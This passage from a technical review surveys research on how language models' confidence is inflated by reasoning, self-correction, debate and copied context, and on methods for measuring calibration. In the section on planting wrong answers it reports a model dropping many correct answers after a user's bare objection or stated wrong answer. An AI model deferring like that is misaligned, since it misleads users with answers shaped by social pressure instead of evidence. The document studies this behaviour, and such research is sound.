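| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
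| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

An answer that stays the same after reasoning is more likely to be right, so confidence in it should be higher than the average for direct answers. But ECE, which compares confidence with actual accuracy on the same questions, rose in all seven models, so confidence increased more than the agreement between the two answers justified. The two OpenAI models still had a lower ECE over all questions, probably because reasoning corrected some of their mistakes.

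The inflated probabilities still carried some information. In one example from Fu and colleagues, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong option and gave it 94%, whereas correct reasoning usually led to more than 99%. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compares several choices of tokens for measuring confidence. Confidence in the final answer tokens correlated only weakly with accuracy. Confidence over the whole last part of the response correlated with accuracy much more strongly than confidence over the first part.

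One proposed correction, from *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025), uses a single run to estimate the average confidence in an answer over possible reasoning. It uses the model's attention weights to find at most ten reasoning tokens that most influenced the answer. It then swaps in alternative tokens that had a probability above 0.01, one at a time, and adds up the results. This is practical to compute, but changing one token at a time cannot represent a run in which the model approaches the problem differently.

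### Agreement and stated confidence after reasoning

Running the model several times and counting how often each answer appears estimates the same average directly, because each run draws a new chain of reasoning. Welch and colleagues found that agreement among ten runs still ranked answers reliably when the models reasoned, and often ranked them better than it did without reasoning.

Agreement between runs can rank answers well but still be too low or too high as a probability. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. On school-level problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but many runs went wrong in different ways. If 30 of 50 runs give the right answer and the other 20 give different wrong answers, agreement is 0.6 even though the most common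 answer is right. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on a harder set based on competition mathematics.

The underconfidence fits Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration in base models, which assumes that a model can predict how often it will end up with each answer. A model can do this for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a problem it has yet to work out. To test this, they trained small add-ons to base models to predict the models' final answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the add-ons predicted the answers well. Reasoning is useful because it can reach answers the model could not predict beforehand, but that unpredictability also removes the mechanism that would keep agreement calibrated.

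The best evidence that reasoning improves confidence comes from models' stated ratings. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. The models answered questions from six datasets and rated their confidence on a ten-step scale. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on all of the study's calibration measures.

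Greater accuracy cannot explain all of this. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, GLM-4 was right 81% of the time and its reasoning version, GLM-Z1, 82%, but GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.084 for GLM-4, and an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.675. On another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 and still had the better ECE and AUROC. Part of the difference arose because non-reasoning models used little of the confidence scale. For example, Qwen2.5 32B chose one of the top two ratings for more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers.

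Yoon and colleagues also stopped a model at successive points in its reasoning and had it give its answer and confidence. On one history question, the model answered "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again after it rejected him. Across many questions, the reasoning models' calibration gradually improved as their reasoning progressed, while the ordinary models' calibration did not improve significantly.

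The improvement depended on the kind of reasoning. Calibration got significantly worse when Yoon and colleagues removed passages in which the model explored alternatives or backtracked. Asking a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little. Ordinary models became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of exploring and checking, so the improvement did not require special training.

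Reasoning improved stated confidence in these experiments but made answer-token probabilities less useful in those of Welch and colleagues. A likely reason is that the final token only has to match the conclusion, while a rating can also reflect doubts that came up during the reasoning. The two groups used different models and tasks, so neither study tests this directly. Stated ratings can also rise without good reason, as they did when Rodionov and colleagues put unrelated text in front of identical reasoning.

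### The martingale test

If a reasoner weighs evidence correctly, it should not be able to predict the direction in which its confidence in a fixed answer will move. If it expected to be more confident after further thought, it should already be more confident now. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. For confidence $b_t$ now and $b_{t+1}$ later, the condition is

$$E[b_{t+1} \mid b_t] = b_t$$

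Confidence can still change a great deal, as long as its average stays the same. If it starts at 0.6 and can move only to 0.9 or 0.3, the two outcomes must be equally likely. If it can move only to 0.7 or 0.3, the rise must be three times as likely as the fall. Gemma 3 12B fails this test because its confidence rises by 0.21 on average after it sees its own first answer, an effect called choice-supportive bias.

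The rule applies to confidence in a fixed answer, not in whichever answer the model currently prefers. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4. Half the time, further reasoning raises A to 0.9. The other half, it lowers A to 0.3, and the model switches to B with a confidence of 0.7. Its average confidence in A is still 0.6, but its average confidence in its current answer has risen from 0.6 to 0.8. If the model is calibrated, this increase is justified because its accuracy has also risen from 0.6 to 0.8.

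The rule also fails when we look only at answers that stayed the same. In this example, the model's confidence in A is always 0.9 when it keeps A. A rise in confidence on unchanged answers therefore does not by itself show inflation, and has to be compared with accuracy, as Fu and colleagues did.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the martingale test to simple data such as coin flips. Suppose a model is given 50 flips, 35 of them heads. If it starts by treating every rate of heads as equally likely, it should give the next flip a 36/52, or 0.69, chance of heads. If it first generates 25 more flips itself, its prediction can vary with the number of heads in that series, but the average prediction over many such series must still be 0.69, because the generated flips add no new data about the coin.

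Falck and colleagues use the term "introspective hallucinations" for a change in this average. They gave Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models 50 observed flips, then compared their continuations with those of an exact Bayesian predictor. With 25 invented flips, most models stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100, the models left that range more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The tests did not include ordinary questions or written reasoning, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier.

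He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, brought the test to chain-of-thought reasoning. They gave six models three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning step by step and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. For each type of test, He and colleagues fitted a line relating the change in belief to the belief before it:

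$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If the slope is 0.1 and beliefs of 0.5 do not move, a belief of 0.6 rises to 0.61 after one step, and to 0.76 after ten if the pattern continues.

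The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. The average slope across all the tests was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, most slopes were slightly negative and none differed significantly from zero.

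Random errors in the ratings don't explain the positive scores. They would push the slope below zero, because a belief rated too high at one step would tend to look lower at the next. But GPT-4o rated the wording of the reasoning, so the slope could also be positive if the models wrote more assertively as they approached a conclusion. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people, who each checked about 20 problems.

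On forecasts, tests with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. He et al. take this as evidence that entrenchment reduces accuracy, though a common cause could also explain the correlation across tests. They acknowledge that they did not show this link for paper decisions.

The Martingale Score also misses uniform inflation. If every belief rose by 0.1 at each step, the slope would be zero, and the whole increase would appear in the intercept $\beta_0$. Falck and colleagues' first check would detect this increase because it compares average predictions directly.

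### Treating its own output as evidence

A model may become too sure of its answer because it treats its own words as if someone better informed had written them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is, so the box the expert opens always contains it.

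Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It imitates the expert by picking each box with probability 1/2. It then predicts with certainty that the chosen box contains the prize, because the opened box did in every recording. The correct probability is still 1/2, because the model's choice provides no evidence about the prize, unlike the choice of an expert who knew where it was.

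People who write down the date of a battle have often looked it up, so a date in a document is evidence of when the battle happened. A model trained on such documents may also treat a date it has just made up as evidence.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions, which are actions imposed from outside the process the model has learned to predict. Let $\theta$ be the unknown fact, $a$ the model's action and $o$ what it observes afterwards. Ordinary conditioning and intervention give

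$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second formula leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the factor that makes the action count as evidence about the fact. The model can still learn from the results of its actions. For example, if it writes and runs a program, the program's output is evidence even though the program itself is not.

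A self-deluded model can pass the martingale test. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, picks one at random with those probabilities, and then becomes certain of what it wrote. Its confidence in A goes to 1 in 60% of runs and to 0 in 40%, so the average stays at 0.6 and the test detects no problem, although the model is always certain and often wrong. If the model instead always writes its most probable answer, its confidence in A rises from 0.6 to 1 every time, and the test detects the error. A model can therefore pass the test and still be badly overconfident, and only comparing its confidence with its accuracy will reveal this.

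Ortega and colleagues show that even an ideal predictor of other people's text is not protected from self-delusion, but their argument does not show how often language models make this mistake. If the model already has the relevant fact, as when someone tells it which box holds the prize, conditioning and intervention give the same result. The paper also shows that a system can be trained to treat its own outputs as interventions, but this requires knowing which parts of the data were actions and what information the expert had.

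### Calibration over rounds of self-correction

Engineers sometimes have a model repeatedly criticise and revise its own answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured calibration on MMLU over several rounds of this, without outside feedback. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

ECE tended to rise with the number of rounds. The models' high-probability answers were less accurate by the fifth round than in the first. But Llama 2's accuracy generally fell when it revised its answers without written reasoning, and lower accuracy raises ECE even if confidence stays the same. The R1-trained model's accuracy dipped and then improved, so falling accuracy is less likely to explain its growing overconfidence.

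The calibration errors were also very large. Huang and colleagues report that Llama 2's ECE stayed below 0.7 and the other model's was higher. An overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed the share of questions it gets wrong, so an ECE of 0.7 would mean it answered at most 30% correctly, little better than guessing among four options. We may learn little from these results about models that do well on the test.

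Huang and colleagues then added a correction that divides the logits by a number estimated for each task. They tried applying it before the first round, after every round, or only after the last round. In the abstract, they describe correction after every round as the most effective, but in the results and conclusion they report the lowest ECE for a single correction after the last round. For Llama 2, correcting before the first round or after every round gave a higher ECE than no correction.

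Each revision appears to shift the model's confidence, so an earlier calibration no longer fits. Calibrating after the last revision adjusts the confidence the user sees. However, it cannot restore lost information about which answers are right, because dividing all of an answer's logits by the same number does not change their order.

### Rising confidence in debates

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates between different models. After the opening speeches, before either side had read any of its opponent's arguments, the models' average stated chance of winning was 72.9%. It should have been 50%, since only one side could win each debate.

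Stated confidence then rose in each round. Prasad and Nguyen ran the same number of debates in three other settings, in which each model debated a copy of itself. The table gives the average stated chance of winning, in per cent.

| Setting | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Two copies of the same model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Two copies, each shown the other's confidence | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
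| Two copies, each told its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

The increase fails the martingale test. A strong argument may justifiably raise one side's confidence, but it should lower the other side's by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. In debates between different models, the two sides' stated chances of winning added up to an average of 146% at the start and 167% at the end. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides finished with a stated chance of at least 75%.

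The debate format may have contributed to the overconfidence. Each model stated its chance of winning just after writing its speech and before reading its opponent's speech from the same round, so its latest arguments were always unanswered. A calibrated debater would allow for the speech it had not yet read, especially against a copy of itself. Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% removed the initial overconfidence on average, but confidence still rose by 7 points, mostly between the opening and the rebuttal.

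College debaters in an earlier study put their chances of winning at 65% on average, so people make a similar mistake, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did. Yoon and colleagues had found that reasoning models were better calibrated on questions with known answers, but Prasad and Nguyen found that reasoning models were about as overconfident as ordinary chat models in debates.

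## Why overall calibration scores can miss the inflation, and how to test for it

Researchers usually compute calibration error over all of a model's answers at once, so overconfidence in copied answers can cancel underconfidence in the rest. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of 100 answers. It recalls half of them from its weights, and these are always right. It copies the other half from the context, and these are right 60% of the time. Overall, 80% of the answers are right, so the measured calibration error is zero.

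| Answers | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 50 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Copied | 50 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| All | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

All 100 answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the copied answers are wrong 40% of the time, twice as often as a user who trusts the 0.8 confidence would expect.

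The ECE of zero also depends on the mix of answers. If engineers add a search tool and the share of copied answers rises to 90%, accuracy falls to 0.64 and ECE rises to 0.16, even though the model treats each kind of answer as before.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the term "grouping loss" for the error that remains when a calibrated model is overconfident on some groups and underconfident on others. In the example, the Brier score is 0.16. If the model assigned confidence 1.0 to recalled answers and 0.6 to copied answers, the score would be 0.12, so the grouping loss is 0.04. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports significant grouping loss in language models and finds that calibration differed between well-known and obscure subjects.

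### Why rescaling cannot separate the groups

Temperature scaling, the most common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by one number. If the 0.8 in the example is a P(True), which compares only "true" and "false", dividing the logits by 2 lowers it to 0.67. The confidence is then off by only 0.07 for the copied answers, but by 0.33 for the recalled answers. Any other function of the confidence score has the same problem, because it must turn every 0.8 into the same number. Rescaling can help only where copied and recalled answers already have different scores.

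Temperature scaling can give different probabilities to two answers that both started at 0.8 if there are more than two options. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the probability to 0.67 if one rival has the other 0.2, but to 0.31 if twenty rivals have 0.01 each. However, the difference depends on the number of rivals, not on whether the model copied the answer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested rescaling on 12 base models and four benchmarks. They trained a small network to place questions near each other if the model's confidence was wrong in the same direction, then averaged the errors of neighbouring questions. This identified overconfident and underconfident regions without predefined groups. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark combinations, calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that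 region held 41% of the test questions on average.

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the confidence scores, both reduced the overall error. But their effects varied between regions, and they often worsened calibration in regions that were already well calibrated. A correction based on the learned regions reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions.

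### Calibration within groups

A more direct remedy is to measure calibration separately for copied and recalled answers. For confidence $f$ and a group $g$, a standard measure is

$$K(f,g) = \sum_v P(f=v \mid g)\,\bigl(v-\mathrm{acc}(v,g)\bigr)^2$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(v,g)$ is the accuracy of the group's answers with confidence $v$. In the example, $K$ is 0.04 for recalled answers and 0.04 for copied ones, but 0 for all answers together.

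A score is multicalibrated if this error is small for every group in a chosen collection of groups, which can overlap. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). They point out that a model could be perfectly calibrated overall while being overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals.

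One of their algorithms finds the group and confidence level with the largest squared gap, multiplied by the share of answers affected. It shifts those confidences to match the observed accuracy, then repeats until the remaining errors are small. In the example, it would move the copied answers to 0.6 and the recalled answers to 1.0. It can do this because it is given each answer's group, which the confidence score does not contain.

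In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found a real case much like the invented one. They measured P(True) for answers by Qwen3-8B and corrected it for the topic of the question. Among computer-security questions with a corrected confidence of 70–80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model's reasoning had seriously considered more than one answer, compared with 90.6% on the other 53 questions, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

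They then used another model to answer ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it revised an earlier claim or expressed uncertainty. Grouping answers by these features as well as by topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks. Self-corrected answers were one of the groups, but the benchmark questions came without documents, so the study did not compare recalled answers with answers copied from a source. The same algorithm could use copying as a group.

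Group corrections require answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and they may not carry over to new questions. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted topic corrections on PopQA, where the model was right 21% of the time, and applied them to MMLU, where it was right 83% of the time, the Brier score worsened from 0.233 to 0.432. With the reasoning groups included, it worsened only to 0.269. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) write in *MCGrad* that having to name groups by hand has also limited the use of multicalibration in industry. Their method avoids this and runs in hundreds of models at Meta.

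Small groups cause another problem, because ECE falls as the number of answers grows, even if calibration stays the same (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). If a group's confidence and true accuracy are both 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and observed accuracy of 0.07 with 20 answers and 0.007 with 2,000. If a study has few copied answers and many recalled ones, the copied answers will tend to have the higher ECE for this reason alone. Comparing equal numbers of answers avoids this bias. Reporting the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy also avoids it, because chance errors in the two directions then cancel.

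It can also be hard to tell which answers are copied. Checking whether an answer's words occur in the context flags too many answers as copied, since 93% of the content tokens from Kook and colleagues' search agents matched the context. Asking the question again without the context is a useful second check. If the model gives the same answer, it may have recalled the answer rather than copied it, even though the answer also appears in a document.

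### Discrimination and answers to the same question

ECE can be zero even if every answer gets the same confidence, so researchers should report AUROC as well. In the example of 100 answers, every score is 0.8, so AUROC is 0.5. Scores of 1.0 for recalled answers and 0.6 for copied ones would raise it to 0.81. Temperature scaling the P(True) scores would leave AUROC at 0.5.

ECE and AUROC can change very differently. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured both on trivia questions before and after a user told Qwen2.5-7B that its answer was wrong and suggested an incorrect alternative.

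| Reading | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Length-normalised answer probability | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The misleading suggestion affected the answer probability most, making it much less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Researchers who measured only stated confidence would find that the suggestion had improved calibration, even though the model's average stated confidence was about 0.3 below its accuracy both before and after.

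AUROC can be misleading too, because it compares answers to different questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, then answers a hard question ten times and gets it right once. If it gives every answer to the easy question a confidence of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1, its AUROC is 0.90. But AUROC within each question is 0.5, because all ten answers have the same confidence, which therefore can't help anyone choose among them. Anyone who uses confidence to choose between runs, as in weighted voting, needs the AUROC within each question.

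Comparing answers to the same question also holds difficulty constant. If a model searches mainly when it doesn't know the answer, its copied answers will come from harder questions than its recalled ones. Copied answers could then be more overconfident because the questions are hard, even if copying has no effect on confidence. To show that copying raised confidence, researchers have to ask the same question again with a different context.

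### Paired comparisons

The experiments below change one feature of the context and measure the model's confidence in the same answer to the same question before and after the change. If the change provides no evidence about the answer, the average difference in confidence should be zero, and any average rise is inflation. If it does provide evidence, some rise is justified, and the experiment has to compare the confidence after the change with accuracy or with Bayes' rule.

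Because each question appears in both versions, the statistical test should use the paired differences. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these differences by size and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases. It suits stated confidence, which tends to cluster at a few values and rarely follows a bell curve. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used it for confidence and Brier scores.

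ECE can't be calculated for a single question, so they used a paired bootstrap, which also works for AUROC. They drew 1,000 random samples of the data, calculated the difference in ECE between the two versions for each sample, and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. If a study scores several answers to each question, each sample should keep all the answers to a question together, because they are not independent.

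A statistically significant difference can still be small. Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentage was only 1.5 points higher for its "own" answers than for a user's, but with so many pairs this was significant at the 1% level. The change in ECE, 0.02, was not significant.

### Planting a wrong answer

In this design, a user message or a document states a wrong answer, and the researcher measures how much the model's confidence in that answer rises. If the prompt says that the answer was drawn at random from the options, no rise is justified. The Wilcoxon test is suitable for analyzing the change in confidence.

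Without such a statement, planting only wrong answers will exaggerate the inflation. A document from a source that is right 70% of the time should raise confidence in the document's answer even when that answer is wrong, because the reader cannot tell which documents are mistaken. A fairer test plants right and wrong answers in proportions that match the stated reliability, then compares confidence with accuracy over all of them.

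The model may also be deferring to a user's objection rather than copying the answer. Tran distinguished these two explanations by varying the follow-up message after Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without giving an answer | 12 | 71 |
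| States the right answer without objecting | 57 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Tran concludes that the model changes its answer in response to the answer stated in the user's message, not the user's stance. This fits the finding that the model rarely corrected a wrong answer unless the message contained the right one. It fits less well with the finding that the model abandoned nearly as many right answers after a bare objection as after a message stating a wrong answer. Abandoning a right answer is therefore evidence of copying only if the model switched to the wrong answer stated in the message.

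McNemar's test is the appropriate paired test for outcomes such as right or wrong. It counts only the questions where the outcome changed. If a message had no systematic effect, changes in each direction would be about equally common. After an objection, 71 answers changed from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, which is far too lopsided to be chance. After agreement, the counts were 8 and 2, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.11).

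Wording can matter as much as content, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that ECE, Brier score and AUROC do not account for wording. Tran therefore repeated the experiment with 27 paraphrases. On average, messages that named the right answer corrected 27.5% of the items, compared with 2.6% for messages that named no answer.

Automatic scoring can also mistake a rejection for agreement. A program that searches for the name "Edward Hopper" would count the reply "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" as answering Edward Hopper. When a language model graded Mistral 7B's full replies instead, the share counted as accepting a right answer stated by the user fell from 72% to 55%.

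### Showing or hiding the first answer

In their latitude experiments, Kumaran and colleagues compared a model's confidence when its first answer was visible with its confidence when a placeholder replaced that answer. Higher confidence when the answer is visible indicates inflation. The Wilcoxon test is suitable for comparing confidence between the two conditions, and McNemar's test is suitable for comparing how often the model keeps its answer.

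The test should compare the visible version with the hidden version, not with the first reading. The first answer is the option that scored highest on the first reading, partly by chance, so its probability will tend to fall on a second reading whatever the prompt contains. The visible and hidden prompts should also be the same length.

The confidence measure has to work both when the model can see its answer and when it can't. A model cannot state its confidence in an answer it cannot see, so researchers usually have to use the probabilities of fixed options. Showing the answer can also introduce ownership bias. For example, in their study of declining to answer, Kumaran and colleagues used a confidence prompt that labels the visible text "Your previous answer". A third version that shows the answer without saying whose it was would separate the effect of seeing the answer from the effect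 of being told it is the model's own.

A model can keep its answer without being influenced by seeing it. Tran took 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice and asked them again in a new conversation, without the earlier answers. The model got none right, so these errors came from its weights or from how it read the questions.

A small sample can make it hard to rule out an effect. Before one of his replications, Tran decided that a correction rate of 15% would count against his claim that messages without an answer rarely help. One such message corrected 6 of 61 errors by Qwen2.5-32B, or 10%, but the confidence interval reached 20%. On 269 new errors the rate was 12%, and the interval still reached 16%.

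### Changing who gave the answer

This design measures ownership bias by attributing the same answer either to the model or to someone else. The Wilcoxon test suits the confidence scores, and the paired bootstrap suits expected calibration error (ECE).

Deference to users can mask this bias by raising the model's confidence in answers that come from them. If ownership raises confidence in the model's own answers by 0.20 and deference raises confidence in users' answers by 0.15, the measured difference is only 0.05. Attributing the answer to another model, or to nobody, helps separate the two effects. Changing the speaker often also means changing "your answer" to "the answer", so a careful study would test each wording in each position.

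Both versions show the answer, so comparing them cannot detect inflation they share. Adding up the model's confidence in all the options of a multiple-choice question can reveal some of it.

### Replacing the document

To test whether a document inflates confidence, one can replace it with an unrelated document of the same length and score the same answer again. This comparison alone cannot show why confidence changed, because the original document differs in its topic and in containing the answer. Four versions of the prompt allow more specific comparisons:

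| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Unrelated document against no document | Effect of added text |
| Related document without the answer against unrelated document | Effect of the topic |
| Related document with the answer against the same document without it | Effect of stating the answer |

The Wilcoxon test fits each comparison of confidence, and McNemar's test fits changes in whether the answer is right.

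An unrelated document is not always neutral, as Rodionov and colleagues showed with extracts from Shakespeare. Related text that lacks the answer can do more damage. Tran gave four models a single retrieved sentence after they had answered a trivia question. When the first answer was wrong, the top-ranked sentence led to a right answer in 90 of 111 cases if it contained the answer and in 20 of 330 if it did not. When the first answer was right, sentences without the answer made the models abandon up to 70% of their answers.

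A document that states the answer gives the model evidence as well as text to copy, so in the last comparison, only the part of any rise in confidence that exceeds what Bayes' rule allows is inflation.

Confidence can also be too high without rising. *NOVA* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt always included a passage with the right answer, and other passages were added to it. Adding passages that contradicted the right answer made calibration much worse, but average confidence hardly changed. By Bayes' rule, credible contradictory evidence should have lowered it. Checking only for a rise in confidence would therefore have missed the problem.

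## Training a model on pairs of answers to reveal what it does not know

The experiments above measure how much an answer in the context raises a trained model's confidence. Pair prediction, a training method Johnson and colleagues proposed, makes that rise informative about what the model does not know. The method trains the model to predict one expert's answer to a question, then to predict a second expert's independent answer after seeing the first.

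Johnson and colleagues compare the model to a student who can cheat by looking at someone else's answer. Cheating doesn't help a student who already knows the answer. It also doesn't help on a question with several good answers, as long as the model knows how often experts give each one. For example, if a model asked to name an Australian city gives ten cities a probability of 0.1 each, matching how often experts name them, learning that the first expert said Perth doesn't help it predict the second expert's answer. But if the model gives Canberra and Sydney 0.5 each as the capital, seeing one expert's answer should raise the probability of that answer to nearly 1.

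### Second-order calibration

Suppose a bag holds identical-looking coins, half of which land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart should give every coin a 0.5 probability of heads. This prediction is calibrated, but it differs from each coin's true probability by 0.4.

Johnson and colleagues describe this with a grouping function $\Phi$, which puts inputs in the same group if the model treats them alike. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, meaning how often experts would give it. Ordinary calibration requires the model's prediction to equal the average true probability in the group:

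$$\hat p(y \mid x) = E\bigl[\,p(y \mid X) \mid \Phi(X) = \Phi(x)\,\bigr]$$

Second-order calibration also requires the model to report correctly how much the true probabilities vary within the group. For a single answer, this is the variance

$$V(y \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl[\,p(y \mid X) \mid \Phi(X) = \Phi(x)\,\bigr]$$

The full definition uses a covariance matrix, which also shows how the probabilities of different answers vary together. For the coins in the bag, each coin's true probability is 0.4 from the average, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16. If all the coins were fair, the variance would be zero.

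Flipping each coin twice can distinguish these cases, because the two flips match 50% of the time if the coins are fair and 82% of the time if they come from the bag. One flip per coin is not enough, because about half the flips are heads either way. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a model assigns each X-ray in a set a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Two doctors judging independently will disagree about half the time if every scan is truly ambiguous, but they will always agree if half the scans clearly show the need for a cast and the rest clearly don't.

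*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends pair prediction to numerical outputs. It proves that a model trained with only one answer per input can estimate its total uncertainty but cannot separate the epistemic part from the aleatoric part. Other methods for separating them rely on assumptions about how the data arose.

### Why predicting pairs is enough

Johnson and colleagues' main theorem is that a model with ordinary calibration on pairs of answers is second-order calibrated on single answers. The converse also holds, and each second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs.

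The proof relies on the two answers being independent. For any one question, the probability of the pair $(y_1, y_2)$ is then the product $p(y_1 \mid x)\,p(y_2 \mid x)$. A calibrated model that cannot distinguish the questions in a group predicts the average of this product:

$$\hat p(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = E\bigl[\,p(y_1 \mid X)\,p(y_2 \mid X) \mid \Phi(X) = \Phi(x)\,\bigr]$$

Subtracting the product of the two averages, $\hat p(y_1 \mid x)\,\hat p(y_2 \mid x)$, leaves the covariance of the true probabilities, which is what second-order calibration requires.

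A language model reads the question followed by both answers and learns to predict the answers' tokens with the usual loss. This loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards calibration on pairs, though a model with too little capacity or data may not become calibrated.

### Scoring an answer twice

After training, nobody needs to supply an expert's answer. The model scores an answer $y$ as the first answer, which gives $p_1(y)$. It then scores $y$ as the second answer with $y$ already in place as the first, which gives $p_2(y \mid y)$. The two scores give a variance and a confidence:

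$$V = p_1(y)\,\bigl(p_2(y \mid y) - p_1(y)\bigr) \qquad\qquad C = \frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y \mid y)}$$

Johnson and colleagues call these the cheat-corrected epistemic variance and the cheat-corrected epistemic confidence. If a coin from the bag lands heads on its first flip, the probability that it is a coin that favours heads is 0.9. The probability that it lands heads again is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82.

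| Coin | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $V$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of 0.9 or 0.1, unknown which | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The 0.82 is inflated. It would be the right probability of heads if someone had flipped the coin and got heads, but here "heads" is only the model's guess, so the probability should still be 0.5. Reporting 0.82 would mean treating the model's own output as evidence. Pair prediction instead uses the rise from 0.5 to 0.82 to measure what the model doesn't know about the coin.

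Dividing by $p_2$ also removes uncertainty about wording. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to all ten possible values of a certain digit of π, and experts say "That is 7" in 20% of their replies when the digit is 7. The model gives this reply a probability of 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. When the same reply is already given as the first answer, the model treats the digit as 7 and gives the reply a probability of 0.2 as the second answer. The confidence $C$ is 0.02/0.2, or 0.1, which is the probability the model assigns to the digit being 7. If the model were instead certain that the digit is 7, both probabilities would be 0.2, so $C$ would be 1 despite the reply's low probability.

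### What the two scores guarantee

For a model that is calibrated on pairs, $V$ limits how far its prediction is likely to be from the true probability. By Chebyshev's inequality, the distance is at least $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ in at most a fraction $\beta$ of cases. With $\beta = 0.05$, if $V$ is 0.0005, at least 95% of the true probabilities are within 0.1 of the prediction. If $V$ is 0.16, the distance is 1.79, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

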